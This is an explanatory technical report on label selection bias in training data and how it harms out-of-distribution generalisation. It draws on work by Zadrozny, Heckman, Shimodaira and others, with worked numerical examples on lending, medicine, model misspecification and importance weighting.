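# How label selection bias in training data degrades out-of-distribution generalisation

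## What label selection bias is

Label selection bias arises when the examples that have labels, and can therefore be used to train a model, are not a random sample of the cases the model will be used on. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records contain no outcomes for the applicants it turned down. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to the American online lender LendingClub. About one in seven (53,367) became loans with a known repayment outcome. A model trained on those loans would still have to score every applicant, including the kinds of people LendingClub did not lend to.

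The features of an example, written x, are the facts available at the moment of prediction: here income, credit score and the like. The label, y, is what the model should predict, here repayment or default. The selection variable, s, equals 1 if the example enters the labelled training set and 0 if it does not. The training distribution is that of the examples with s = 1, and the target distribution is that of the cases on which the lender will use the model. If those cases come from the same pool of applicants from which the lender picked its borrowers, a single formula connects the two:

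$$P(x, y \mid s=1) = P(x, y)\,\frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y)}{P(s=1)}$$

The fraction is the chance of selection for one kind of case divided by the average chance. If it is above 1, that kind of case makes up a larger share of the training set than of the target population. There is no bias if it equals 1 for every kind of case. Out-of-distribution generalisation is accuracy on cases from a distribution other than the training distribution. The generalisation gap is a model's error on the target distribution minus its error on the training distribution, so a larger gap means worse generalisation.

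### What selection can depend on

Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguished four cases by asking what s depends on.

The selection of labelled examples may be random. A lender that gave loans to a randomly chosen tenth of its applicants would have a smaller but unbiased data set.

Selection may depend only on the features, so that P(s|x, y) = P(s|x). Zadrozny's example is a model that predicts whether an animal species lives in a place from the characteristics of that place. Data is easier to gather in some regions than in others, so the records might cover many roadside sites and few remote ones. As long as the surveyors choose sites without regard to whether the animal is present, the sample misrepresents the mix of places but not the relation between place and animal. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of features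 differs between training and target but the label's probability given the features does not. Zadrozny points out that the condition requires x to include every variable that affects selection. For a model of a treatment's side-effects, that means everything doctors consider when they decide whom to treat, even facts with no direct bearing on side-effects.

Selection may also depend only on the label. For example, a payments company might keep every confirmed fraud for training but only a random one in a hundred of its honest payments. The training set then contains typical frauds and typical honest payments, but if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, about one in eleven of the training examples will be. This is called label shift, because the frequencies of the labels differ from those in the full data while the distribution of features within each label stays the same. The odds of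 fraud rise by the same factor of 100 for every kind of payment, so a company that knows its sampling rates can undo the distortion.

Selection bias is hardest to correct when selection depends on both the features and the label, because there is then no independence to exploit. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, describe how this happens in hospitals. A model sees only a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, while the doctor who decides on further testing also sees symptoms and blood results. Suppose that one in ten patients with a certain trace has the disease, and that doctors test 90% of the ill and 10% of the well. Half of the tested patients with that trace will be ill, compared with one in 82 of the untested. The probability of disease given the same trace therefore differs between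 the two groups, which is concept shift. According to Zadrozny, the mapping from features to labels cannot be learned from such a sample unless the variables that control selection are available for all the examples, selected or not.

Mansouri uses a number, Γ, to limit the degree of this kind of concept shift. For cases with the same features, the odds of the outcome among hidden cases may differ from the odds among observed cases by at most a factor of Γ. When Γ = 1, the odds are equal, which is selection on features again. The invented hospital above would need Γ = 81. An ill patient's odds of being tested there are also 81 times a well patient's, and such a ratio is one way to measure bias strength, meaning how unequal the selection probabilities are.

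Statisticians met the same distinctions earlier, in the study of missing data, and their vocabulary is still in wide use.

| Selection depends on | Example | Missing-data term | Type of shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Loans by lottery | Missing completely at random | None |
| Features only | Wildlife records from easily reached places | Missing at random | Covariate shift |
| Label only | All frauds, few honest payments | Not missing at random | Label shift |
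| Features and label | Tests ordered on signs outside the model's data | Not missing at random | Concept shift, usually with covariate shift as well |

The term "missing at random" is misleading, because it means random once the features are fixed and so covers selection that is not random overall. Zadrozny gave no missing-data name to selection on the label alone, so the table follows *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022), which classes any selection affected by the label as "not at random". This fits the statisticians' definition, since the chance that a label is missing depends on the label itself. But the grouping hides a practical difference, because known sampling rates can be used to correct the fraud data but not the hospital's. The other common scheme, used in the survey *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*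 (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), has only covariate shift and concept shift. Selection on the label usually involves both, because a change in label frequencies generally alters both the mix of features and the label's probability given the features.

Deciding which row a real data set belongs in can be difficult, and specialists disagree. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, studies a German bank that used a scorecard of thirteen characteristics to accept 4,000 of 9,780 credit applications. Bücker treats the missing outcomes as not at random "by construction", because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. That does not follow on Zadrozny's definition, under which a decision based only on the thirteen recorded characteristics would be selection on features, however well they predict default. The classification would change only if the decision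 also used information from outside the file. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, whose examples include lending, hiring and medicine, assume that recorded features account for the selection, and they acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested directly from the data.

A model's own output can also determine which examples get labels. Corbin and colleagues consider software that advises doctors against laboratory tests with predictable results. If the doctors always comply, selection depends only on the recorded features, because the software computes its advice from them. Selection also depends on unrecorded facts about the patient if those facts affect whether doctors comply.

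### Missing labels and wrong labels

Choosing which examples to label in a biased way is a different problem from labelling them wrongly, though one data set can easily have both. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with university admissions. The university wants students with potential, which it cannot measure, so it uses grades as a proxy. If discrimination gives men and women of equal potential different grades, the labels are skewed, and Rateike and colleagues call this label bias. The university also sees grades only for the students it admitted, which is selection bias. Correcting every grade would still leave the rejected applicants without grades, and admitting students by lottery would leave the grades as skewed as before.

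Missing labels can become wrong labels when someone fills them in. If a hospital records "no disease" for every patient it never tested, it mislabels those who have the disease, and later users of the data may be unable to tell which negatives came from a test.

### What "agnostic" adds

Some papers call selection bias *agnostic* when the modeller does not know the target distribution, regardless of how the selection works. *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias* (Shen, Cui and colleagues, 2017) defines the agnostic setting as one in which "we do not know how the distribution shifts" between the training data and the unseen test data. Liu and colleagues include the same condition in their definition of out-of-distribution generalisation, in which the test distribution differs from the training distribution and remains unknown throughout training. If the modeller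 has some data from the target, even without labels, the problem is called domain adaptation.

A lender that keeps the forms of rejected applicants knows the features of the whole pool and lacks only the outcomes, so it is not in the agnostic position. It has the data needed for Zadrozny's correction, which estimates each applicant's chance of selection from a sample of x and s without labels. If the same lender opened in a new country and had no applications from there yet, it would be in the agnostic position and could not compute the correction.

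### Where the term comes from

The idea reached machine learning from econometrics. Heckman's 1977 working paper, *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, usually cited in its 1979 journal version, examined the errors that can arise when economists estimate wages from people who have jobs. Heckman used a 1967 American survey of women aged 30 to 44. A woman's market wage is observed only if she works, and she works partly because her productivity in the market exceeds her productivity at home. Heckman wrote one equation for the wage and another for participation, with the wage observed only when the participation equation gives a positive value. If the unmeasured influences on the two are related, the average error among working women is no longer zero, and a regression fitted to them has an omitted variable. Heckman estimated this missing term from each woman's probability of working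 and added it to the regression. In the survey data, Heckman found that selection mattered for estimates of labour supply but found little evidence that it mattered for hourly wages.

Heckman also distinguished censored samples, where the data allow an estimate of the probability that a case is observed, from truncated samples, where they do not. The term "agnostic" is now used to make a similar distinction.

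Zadrozny extended the problem to classifiers, noting that Heckman's procedure applied only to linear regression. Economists wanted to estimate the true dependence of y on x, and they usually assumed that selection depended on both the features and the label. Zadrozny was concerned with predictive accuracy, argued that selection on features alone was the most important case in practice, and used the name "sample selection bias" only for that case.

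Other fields have their own names for the same problem. Medical statisticians call it verification bias and have written about it since at least 1983, when Begg and Greenes described how estimates of a test's accuracy go wrong if only some patients get the definitive diagnosis. According to Schubert and colleagues, Lakkaraju and co-workers introduced the "selective labels problem" to machine learning in 2017, for outcomes that depend on an earlier decision. Credit analysts call it "sampling bias", as in Kozodoi's *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), and call guessing the outcomes of refused applicants "reject inference". Corbin and colleagues, writing about clinical prediction, call it "label selection".

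The full phrase "label selection bias" appears in *Debiased Graph Neural Networks with Agnostic Label Selection Bias* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Graph neural networks predict a label for each node of a network from the features of the node and its neighbours. Fan and colleagues imagine researchers who label papers in a citation network and, out of personal interest, pick mostly interdisciplinary ones, although the finished model has to classify papers of every sort.

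The term "label selection bias" has no settled usage. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes selection bias in terms of how the inputs were chosen, and lists label shift as a separate category. This report uses "label selection bias" broadly, to mean that an example's chance of receiving a label and entering training depends on its features, its label or both.

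### Four terms for the mechanism

Overlap means that every kind of case in the target population has some chance of being selected for training. The LendingClub data lack it. Mansouri counted 180,903 applications with a recorded credit score below 660, the company's minimum that year, and none led to a loan.

An importance weight is the ratio of a case's probability in the target distribution to its probability in the training distribution. If a lender accepts 20% of all applicants but 5% of self-employed applicants, and each self-employed applicant is equally likely to be accepted, then each self-employed borrower in the training set gets a weight of 4 (20% / 5%). Without overlap, some cases in the target distribution have zero probability in the training distribution, so their weights are undefined.

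A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between features and label, as when a straight line is fitted to a curve. Fan and colleagues think misspecification is likely in graph neural networks because they usually have only a few layers, while real-world graphs are complicated.

A spurious correlation is an association between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but need not hold in the target population. Shen and colleagues give the example of a dog classifier trained mostly on pictures of dogs on grass, which puts a high weight on the grass and then fails on a dog in the snow. Selection can also create such an association where none existed. Heckman warned that having children might appear to affect women's wages in a sample of working women only because children affect which women work.

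## When selection changes what a model learns

A lender that accepts few self-employed applicants will have few records of how they repay, so its estimates for them will be noisy. More lending on the same terms would reduce the noise, but as the biased data accumulate, the estimates can still converge to values that are wrong for the target population. Whether they do depends on what drives the selection and on whether the model can represent the true relation between features and label.

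### Selection on the features

If only the features affect selection, the relation between features and label is the same in the sample as in the population. Zadrozny showed this with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x, s=1) = \frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(s=1 \mid x)} = P(y \mid x)$$

When y has no influence on s, the two selection probabilities are equal, so they cancel. In that case, among applicants with identical files, those who got loans default as often as the others would have.

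Zadrozny used this argument to divide learning methods into "local" and "global". Given unlimited data, a local learner's output depends only on P(y|x), so selection on the features does not affect it as long as every x has some chance of being selected. A global learner's output also depends on P(x), the distribution of the features, which selection changes.

Zadrozny classed logistic regression, which models the log-odds of the label as a weighted sum of the features, as local. To illustrate, she generated 1,000 points with x between −10 and 10 and labels that followed a logistic curve, then kept points with a probability that rose with x. Few points with negative x remained, but the fitted curve did not change.

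Global learners depend on the mix of cases in the training data. Naive Bayes treats the features as independent within each label and multiplies their separate frequencies, which selection distorts in ways that do not cancel. A decision tree chooses its splits by looking at one feature at a time, and selection can change P(y|x₁) even when it leaves P(y|x) for the full set of features unchanged. A soft-margin support vector machine draws a boundary that keeps its total error small, and regions with more training cases contribute more to that total.

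The scheme classed decision trees as global, but in Zadrozny's own test on census data, the decision tree coped well with a biased sample. A year later, Fan, Davidson and colleagues (2005), including Zadrozny, corrected the scheme in *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They pointed out that the equation above describes the data, whereas a learner returns an estimate chosen from a limited family of models. The learner behaves as a local one if that family contains the true relation and as a global one if it does not, so the same method can be local on one data set and global on another.

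| Learner | Class in 2004 | When the 2005 correction reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Local | The true log-odds are not a weighted sum of the features |
| Hard-margin support vector machine | Local | Never strictly, but it has no solution unless a straight boundary separates the labels |
| Naive Bayes | Global | The features really are independent within each label |
| Decision tree | Global | A tree can express the true rule, and selection depends only on features irrelevant to the label |
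| Soft-margin support vector machine | Global | A straight boundary separates the labels |

The experiments behind the correction are weaker than the argument. In one, Fan, Davidson and colleagues generated 100 data sets with 20 yes-or-no features. One feature determined the chance of a positive label, and another determined the chance of selection. Naive Bayes did as well on the biased samples as on the unbiased ones. The test was easy because the features were independent, so selecting on one did not change the distribution of the feature that affected the label.

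They also trained classifiers on older messages from internet discussion groups and tested them on newer ones, with randomly shuffled messages as the control. When the task was to tell messages about the Middle East from messages about guns, the decision tree's error was 10.5% after training on shuffled messages and 20.3% after training on older ones. Logistic regression's error changed by no more than half a percentage point on any of six such tasks, and it was slightly lower with the older messages on two of the three tasks that the paper cites as showing harm. The selection also may not have depended on the features alone. They infer that it did because the label frequencies were equal in the two periods, but those frequencies could stay equal while the link between words and topics changed.

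### A straight line through a curve

A small calculation shows this more convincingly than these experiments do. Suppose that y = x² exactly, and that x takes the values 0, 1 and 2 equally often in the target population. The model is a straight line fitted by least squares to unlimited data.

| Training shares of x = 0, 1, 2 | Fitted line | Squared error on training distribution | Squared error on target distribution | Generalisation gap |
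|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 2.00x − 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 45%, 45%, 10% | 1.63x − 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 1.20x − 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

No straight line passes through all three points, so every line has some error, and least squares puts the largest errors where training cases are scarce. At x = 2 the true value is 4, and the three lines predict 3.67, 3.05 and 2.34. The last line is the least accurate there but has the lowest training error, so someone who checked only training error would choose it.

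A quadratic model has no error in any of these cases, because y = x² is its best fit whatever the shares are, as long as some of the data is at x = 2. Without data there, infinitely many quadratics would pass through the remaining two points, and their predictions at x = 2 could be anything.

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) defines the best coefficients for a linear model as those with the lowest error on the target distribution. A misspecified model trained on a biased sample instead converges on the best line for the sample, which can slope in the opposite direction from the best line for the target. Kanamori and Shimodaira, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), used the curve y = x³ − x with added noise. In their training cases, x was centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and in their target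 cases it was centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best line for the training distribution has a slope of +0.5, and the best line for the target has a slope of −0.73.

Selection can harm classification just as badly. Hein, also writing in the book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, used a two-by-two checkerboard in which diagonally opposite squares share a label. The bottom two squares supplied 80% of the training cases, while 70% of the target cases fell in one top square. P(y|x) was the same in both distributions. A straight boundary that separates the bottom squares correctly gets both top squares wrong. Over 20 runs with 200 training examples each, a support vector machine limited to straight boundaries had an average error of 28.8% on the training distribution and 72.4% on the target, which is worse than guessing. A version with a flexible boundary had errors of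 5.3% and 7.9%.

### Why a correct model needs no correction

The general result came before both the local–global scheme and its correction. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. He asked how to weight the training examples when the features have a different distribution in the target population. The best weights are the importance weights if the model is misspecified and the sample is large, but equal weights if the model is correctly specified, as if there had been no selection. With moderate amounts of data, the best weights lie between these extremes.

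Tian (2024) shows in *Lecture 3* that, at any given x, the expected log loss (the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises) is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Any other probabilities add a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a non-negative measure of how much two distributions differ. So if one setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities everywhere, it minimises the loss at every x, and therefore the average loss under any distribution of x. A misspecified model has no such setting. Improving its fit at one x worsens its fit at another, so the parameters it learns depend on the mix of training cases.

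Shimodaira's result left open how well plain maximum likelihood does with limited data, and whether some method outside the weighted family could beat it. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both questions. They proved that, once the sample is large enough, the excess error on the target is at most of the order of

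$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

Here n is the number of training examples. The two matrices are the Fisher information under the target (T) and training (S) distributions, which measures how precisely an example from each distribution determines the parameters. "Excess" means the error beyond that of the best possible parameters. They also proved a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no other method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

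If there is no shift, the trace in the formula equals the number of parameters. Selection can increase the trace, or reduce it by favouring especially informative cases, but the error still falls in proportion to 1/n. For the quadratic model above, with noise added to the labels, the trace is 3 when the shares are equal, 4.8 when they are 45/45/10 and 18.0 when they are 49/49/2. The 49/49/2 sample therefore has to be about six times as large as an unbiased one to give the same accuracy on the target. The straight line would still have an error of 0.93 however many examples were used.

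Ge and colleagues argue that their result is increasingly important in practice because very large models are nearly well specified. But their main theorem assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, and a neural network that can represent the true rule may still learn a different rule that fits the training data equally well.

In another chapter of the 2009 book, Storkey interpreted Shimodaira's work differently. In his view, weighting a straight line towards the target cases means using a simple model in one region and not trying to fit the rest. That saves computation, but a model rich enough to describe the whole range would not need the weights.

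Liu, Schechtman and colleagues (2026) combine the two conditions, a correct model and sufficiently varied data, in *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions*. A hospital can learn a patient's readmission risk after a four-day stay only by discharging similar patients after four days. In their simulations, discharging patients once their predicted risk passed a threshold produced a narrow range of stays, so the hospital never observed some combinations of patient and stay. They compared this with a rule that discharges patients in order of priority until a target number remains. Because daily arrivals vary randomly, that rule eventually discharges every type of patient after every length of stay. They proved that retraining without weights then converges on the true risks if the model is well specified. In simulations, the rule cut the error of the risk estimates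 by 24–25% compared with existing policies.

### How an irrelevant feature gets a weight

With more than one feature, misspecification can also make a model rely on a feature that has no bearing on the label. In their 2022 paper on graph neural networks, Fan, Wang and colleagues describe a network of scientists in which most machine-learning researchers happen to collaborate with computer-vision researchers. A model may learn that anyone who works with computer-vision researchers is in machine learning, and then misclassify a machine-learning researcher who doesn't work with them.

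Their explanation adapts a derivation from Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*. It divides the features into stable ones, S, which affect the label in the same way everywhere, and unstable ones, V, which do not affect it at all once S is known. The true relation is

$$Y = \beta_S S + g(S) + \varepsilon$$

where g(S) is a curved part that the model leaves out and ε is random noise. The model is linear, with a weight b_S on S and a weight b_V on V. The correct value of b_V is zero. To keep the algebra short, take one feature of each kind and measure every variable from its average.

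Least squares makes the model's errors uncorrelated with each feature, which gives one equation for V and another for S:

$$b_V = \frac{E[V g(S)]}{E[V^2]} + \frac{E[VS]}{E[V^2]}\,(\beta_S - b_S)$$

$$\beta_S - b_S = -\frac{E[S g(S)]}{E[S^2]} + \frac{E[SV]}{E[S^2]}\,b_V$$

Both papers conclude that b_V will be biased if V is correlated with either S or g(S). The first equation does give that impression, but b_S is also unknown, and the two equations have to hold together. Substituting the second into the first gives

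$$b_V = \frac{E[V\,g_{\perp}(S)]}{(1-\rho^2)\,E[V^2]}$$

where ρ is the correlation between S and V in the training data, and g⊥(S) is what remains of g(S) after subtracting the best straight line in S.

If the model is well specified, g(S) and b_V are both zero, however strongly S and V are correlated. Fan, Wang and colleagues note that the estimates are unbiased in this case. Correlation then only makes the estimates noisier. It multiplies the variance of b_V by 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.3 when ρ = 0.9, and more data will reduce that variance. But if S and V are perfectly correlated in the training set, we can't tell from that data which of them matters, however much of it we have.

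If the model is misspecified, the effect of selection on what it learns depends on whether V is correlated with the part of the curve that the model cannot fit. Suppose patients' temperatures are low, normal or high (S = −1, 0 or 1), each equally common, and Y is 1 for abnormal temperatures and 0 for normal ones. V records which of two hospitals took the measurement, and in the target population half the patients in each temperature group attend each hospital. Hospital A passes on 90% of its abnormal records and 10% of its normal ones for training, while hospital B does the reverse. Selection depends only on the features, and every combination of S and V has some chance of entering the sample.

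A linear model of S and V, fitted to unlimited data of this kind, gives temperature no weight and the hospital a weight of 0.77. It predicts 0.95 for every patient at A and 0.18 for every patient at B. Its squared error is 0.09 on the training distribution and 0.38 on the target. A model that always predicted 0.67 would have an error of 0.22 on the target. In this sample, V is correlated with S² but not with S. If the modeller adds S² as a feature, the weight on the hospital and the error both drop to zero.

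Kuang and colleagues point out that relying on such features improves predictions for cases that resemble the training data, so an ordinary test would not penalise it.

The derivation covers only part of what selection can do to a graph neural network. Fan, Wang and colleagues apply it to the network's last layer and take the features from the earlier layers as given, although biased training affects those too. They also set aside the bias in b_S, arguing that the relation between S and g(S) is stable. The function g is the same everywhere, but the average of S·g(S) in the second equation changes with the mix of S in the sample. The straight line had the same problem at x = 2, with no unstable feature involved.

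### Selection on the label

When the label affects selection, P(y|x) itself differs between the sample and the population. A model that fits the sample perfectly will therefore be wrong about the target. If selection depends on the label alone, the error has a simple form. Writing Bayes' rule once for positive labels and once for negative ones, then dividing, gives

$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid x, s=1)}{P(y=0 \mid x, s=1)} = \frac{P(y=1 \mid x)}{P(y=0 \mid x)} \times \frac{P(s=1 \mid y=1)}{P(s=1 \mid y=0)}$$

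The last fraction does not involve x. In logarithms, the learned log-odds equal the true log-odds plus a constant:

$$\text{learned log-odds} = \text{true log-odds} + \log\frac{P(s=1 \mid y=1)}{P(s=1 \mid y=0)}$$

If positives are nine times as likely as negatives to enter the training set, selection adds log 9, or about 2.2, to the log-odds the model learns. This multiplies the odds by nine. A person with a true risk of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become even, so the model learns a risk of 50%. A true risk of 1% becomes about 8%, and a true risk of 50% becomes 90%.

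The model still ranks the cases in the same order. A bank that wants only the thousand safest applicants would choose the same people as before, but one that sets interest rates from the predicted risks would overcharge nearly everyone. A correctly specified logistic regression absorbs the constant shift in log-odds into its intercept and gets every other coefficient right. For yes-or-no decisions, moving the cut-off is enough, and Hein's chapter gives the formula. If positives are nine times as likely to be selected as negatives, the cut-off should move from the usual 50% to 90%. Without that change, the model would classify as positive everyone whose true risk is above 10%.

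### Selection on both

If selection depends on the features and the label together, the added term is no longer a constant:

$$\log\frac{P(s=1 \mid x, y=1)}{P(s=1 \mid x, y=0)}$$

The model learns the sum of this term and the true log-odds, and the selected data alone are not enough to separate the two. It can therefore learn an association where none exists.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins many times and records a pair only if at least one coin shows heads. Heads–heads, heads–tails and tails–heads each make up a third of the records, and tails–tails never appears. In these records, the second coin shows heads half the time when the first shows heads, and every time when the first shows tails. The first coin therefore helps predict the second in the records, where their correlation is −0.5, even though the tosses are independent.

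A model trained on these records gives the second coin a 50% chance of heads when the first lands heads and a 100% chance when the first lands tails. Its squared error is 0.17 on the records but 0.375 on new tosses. Always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25 on new tosses. A more flexible model would not help, because this one already matches the frequencies in the records exactly. Recording more tosses under the same rule would not help either.

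We can sometimes still tell which label is more likely. Suppose that 80% of the people with certain features enter the training set and that 62.5% of those are positive. Then at least half of all people with those features are positive (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), whatever the labels of the missing 20%. Hein proved a general version of this argument that needs no assumption about how the selection works. However, more than half of the relevant group must have labels, and in the LendingClub data only about one application in seven had a known outcome.

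Hein also showed that bounding the selection ratio limits the damage. Suppose that, for any given features, positives are between half and twice as likely as negatives to enter the sample. A model that has learned the training distribution perfectly can then choose the label that is less likely in the target distribution only where its learned probability lies between one third and two thirds. Even there, this choice adds at most one third to the probability of error. If 15% of target cases fall in that range, selection can raise the error rate by at most 5 percentage points.

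## How error grows with the strength of the selection

Hein's bound gives an upper limit on the harm from selection of a given strength, but it does not show how the harm grows as selection gets stronger. A model with two groups of cases, A and B, each half of the target population, is enough to show this. A share e of the training labels comes from A and the rest from B, so there is no bias when e = 0.5. When e = 0.9, a member of A is nine times as likely as a member of B to have a label.

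### Two groups and 100 labels

Suppose first that the model has a fixed error rate in each group, r_A and r_B. Its error on the training distribution is e·r_A + (1 − e)·r_B, and its error on the target is the plain average of the two rates. Subtracting one from the other gives the generalisation gap:

$$\frac{r_A + r_B}{2} - \big[e\,r_A + (1-e)\,r_B\big] = \left(e - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(r_B - r_A)$$

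The gap grows linearly with e. If the model gets 10% of A and 30% of B wrong, the gap is 4 percentage points at e = 0.7 and 8 points at e = 0.9. It is zero if the model does equally well on both groups, however unbalanced the sample, and negative if the model does worse on the over-represented group.

But the group errors will not stay fixed, because a model with fewer labels from B learns less about B. Suppose the groups have nothing in common, so the model learns about each one only from its own labels. Suppose also that the model's error in a group is one divided by the square root of the number of labels from that group, the same rate at which the error of an average shrinks. With 100 labels in total, the errors are as follows.

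| Share from A (e) | Labels from A and B | Error on A | Error on B | Error on training distribution | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 and 50 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
| 0.7 | 70 and 30 | 0.120 | 0.183 | 0.138 | 0.151 |
| 0.8 | 80 and 20 | 0.112 | 0.224 | 0.134 | 0.168 |
| 0.9 | 90 and 10 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.126 | 0.211 |
| 0.99 | 99 and 1 | 0.101 | 1.000 | 0.109 | 0.550 |

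The target error hardly moves at first and then shoots up. Taking one label from B and giving it to A raises the target error by about 0.00002 when each group has 50 labels, by 0.008 when B has ten, and by 0.146 when B has two. Each label that B loses costs more than the one before, while A gains almost nothing from its ninety-first. The slope of the curve, for n labels in total, is

$$\frac{1}{4\sqrt{n}}\left[(1-e)^{-3/2} - e^{-3/2}\right]$$

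which is zero at e = 0.5 and grows without limit as e approaches 1. Meanwhile the error on the training distribution falls, because that distribution contains more and more of the group the model knows best.

As long as B has some labels, collecting more labels can make up for the selection here, unlike in the case of the straight line fitted to a curve. A sample with e = 0.9 needs 222 labels to match the target error of 100 balanced ones, and a sample with e = 0.99 needs about 1,500.

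### What the groups share

Real groups usually have something in common. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for the error in group g that allows for this:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

Here n_g is the number of labels from the group and n is the total. The first term is the error that only labels from the group can reduce, the second is the error that labels from anyone can reduce, and δ_g is the error that remains with unlimited data. In the table above, the second and third terms are zero and p is ½. If the first term is zero instead, the error does not change with e, because the total is always 100 labels.

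Most cases lie in between. Rolf and colleagues give the example of a linear model in which two groups have the same slopes but different intercepts. Labels from either group help estimate the slopes, but only a group's own labels help estimate its intercept. If half of the 0.141 error at e = 0.5 came from a shared part like the slopes, the target error would be 0.176 instead of 0.211 at e = 0.9, and 0.346 instead of 0.550 at e = 0.99.

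Rolf and colleagues also fitted the formula to five data sets. For photographs of animals and vehicles, classified by whether the subject travels by air or land, p was 0.47 and 0.54 and the shared term was negligible, which is very close to the table. The shared term was the larger term for book reviews, online course records and census data. These fits are only a rough guide, since Rolf and colleagues warn that a range of parameter values fits the same data.

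The formula also implies that some selection is useful, because a sample that moderately favours a rare group gives lower target error than a random one. If the groups are equally hard to learn, the best training share for each group is proportional to its share of the target raised to the power 1/(p + 1). With p = ½, a group that makes up 10% of the target should supply about 19% of the labels.

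For neural networks, how much training on one group helps with another may depend on how the network represents the groups internally. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a random part of each data set, then trained them further on sets of fixed size in which they varied one group's share from 0% to 100%. In one experiment, the networks classified red and green handwritten digits as odd or even. Accuracy on red digits was about the same whether or not the further training included any. Accuracy on digits above five dropped sharply as their share fell, because learning which low digits are odd doesn't help a network classify high ones. On real medical images and online comments, a group's accuracy rose by between 0 and 14 percentage points as its share rose from 0% to 100%.

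Alloula and colleagues also proved a limit on how much changing the mix of groups can change accuracy in one group. The limit is 2ε plus any change in overall accuracy, where ε is the largest difference between the two groups, among cases with the same label, in the probability of any set of internal representations. Their estimates of ε averaged 0.17 for low and high digits and about half that for the two colours, so 2ε is roughly 34 points for the digits and 17 for the colours. The limit is too loose to explain why colour made no difference. The correlation they measured on the real data between ε and the effect of the mix is better evidence that the two are linked. Their main results probably understate the harm from selection, because the first round of training included both groups. When they trained networks from scratch, the loss was up to ten times as sensitive to the mix.

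### How many labels the sample is worth after weighting

Importance weighting restores the right balance between the groups, but it cannot supply the missing information about B. In the two-group model, each label from A gets a weight of 0.5/e and each label from B a weight of 0.5/(1 − e). At e = 0.9, the weights are 0.56 and 5.

Suppose the lender uses the weighted labels to estimate an average over the target population, such as the share of applicants who would repay, and that outcomes vary around their group's average with variance v. The weighted estimate is half of A's average plus half of B's, and its variance is

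$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{v}{en} + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{v}{(1-e)n} = \frac{v}{4e(1-e)n}$$

A balanced sample of N labels would have a variance of v/N, so the weighted sample has the same variance as a balanced sample of N = 4e(1 − e)n labels. This N is its effective sample size. For n = 100, the effective sample size is 84 at e = 0.7, 64 at e = 0.8, 36 at e = 0.9 and 4 at e = 0.99. With more than two groups, or with continuous features, it is n divided by the average squared weight.

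The effective sample size measures only noise and assumes that the weights are right. If the sample was selected on a variable missing from the data, the effective size can be large and the answer still wrong. Weighting also does not change the predictions of a model that learns about each group separately, as in the table.

### General bounds

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that the average squared weight, or second moment, also governs learning in general. They assumed that the weights are known exactly, that each case has one correct label, the same in both distributions, and that the loss on a case lies between 0 and 1. If the learner chooses among H models, then with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them satisfies

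$$\text{target error} \le \text{weighted training error} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,d_2 \ln(H/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{2M\ln(H/\delta)}{3n}$$

where d₂ is the second moment of the weights and M is the largest weight. The ratio n/d₂ inside the square root is the effective sample size. They also proved a lower bound that depends on d₂, so a cleverer proof could not remove it.

With 1,000 candidate models, 95% confidence and 100 labels, the margin above the weighted training error is 0.51 at e = 0.5 and 1.07 at e = 0.9. The second figure is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1, and the first is little better for a yes-or-no label, since random guessing is wrong only half the time. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 8,200 labels at e = 0.5 and 23,300 at e = 0.9. These totals are pessimistic because the bound has to hold for the worst possible problem. Their ratio, 2.8, is more informative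 because it almost exactly matches the ratio of the effective sample sizes (100/36).

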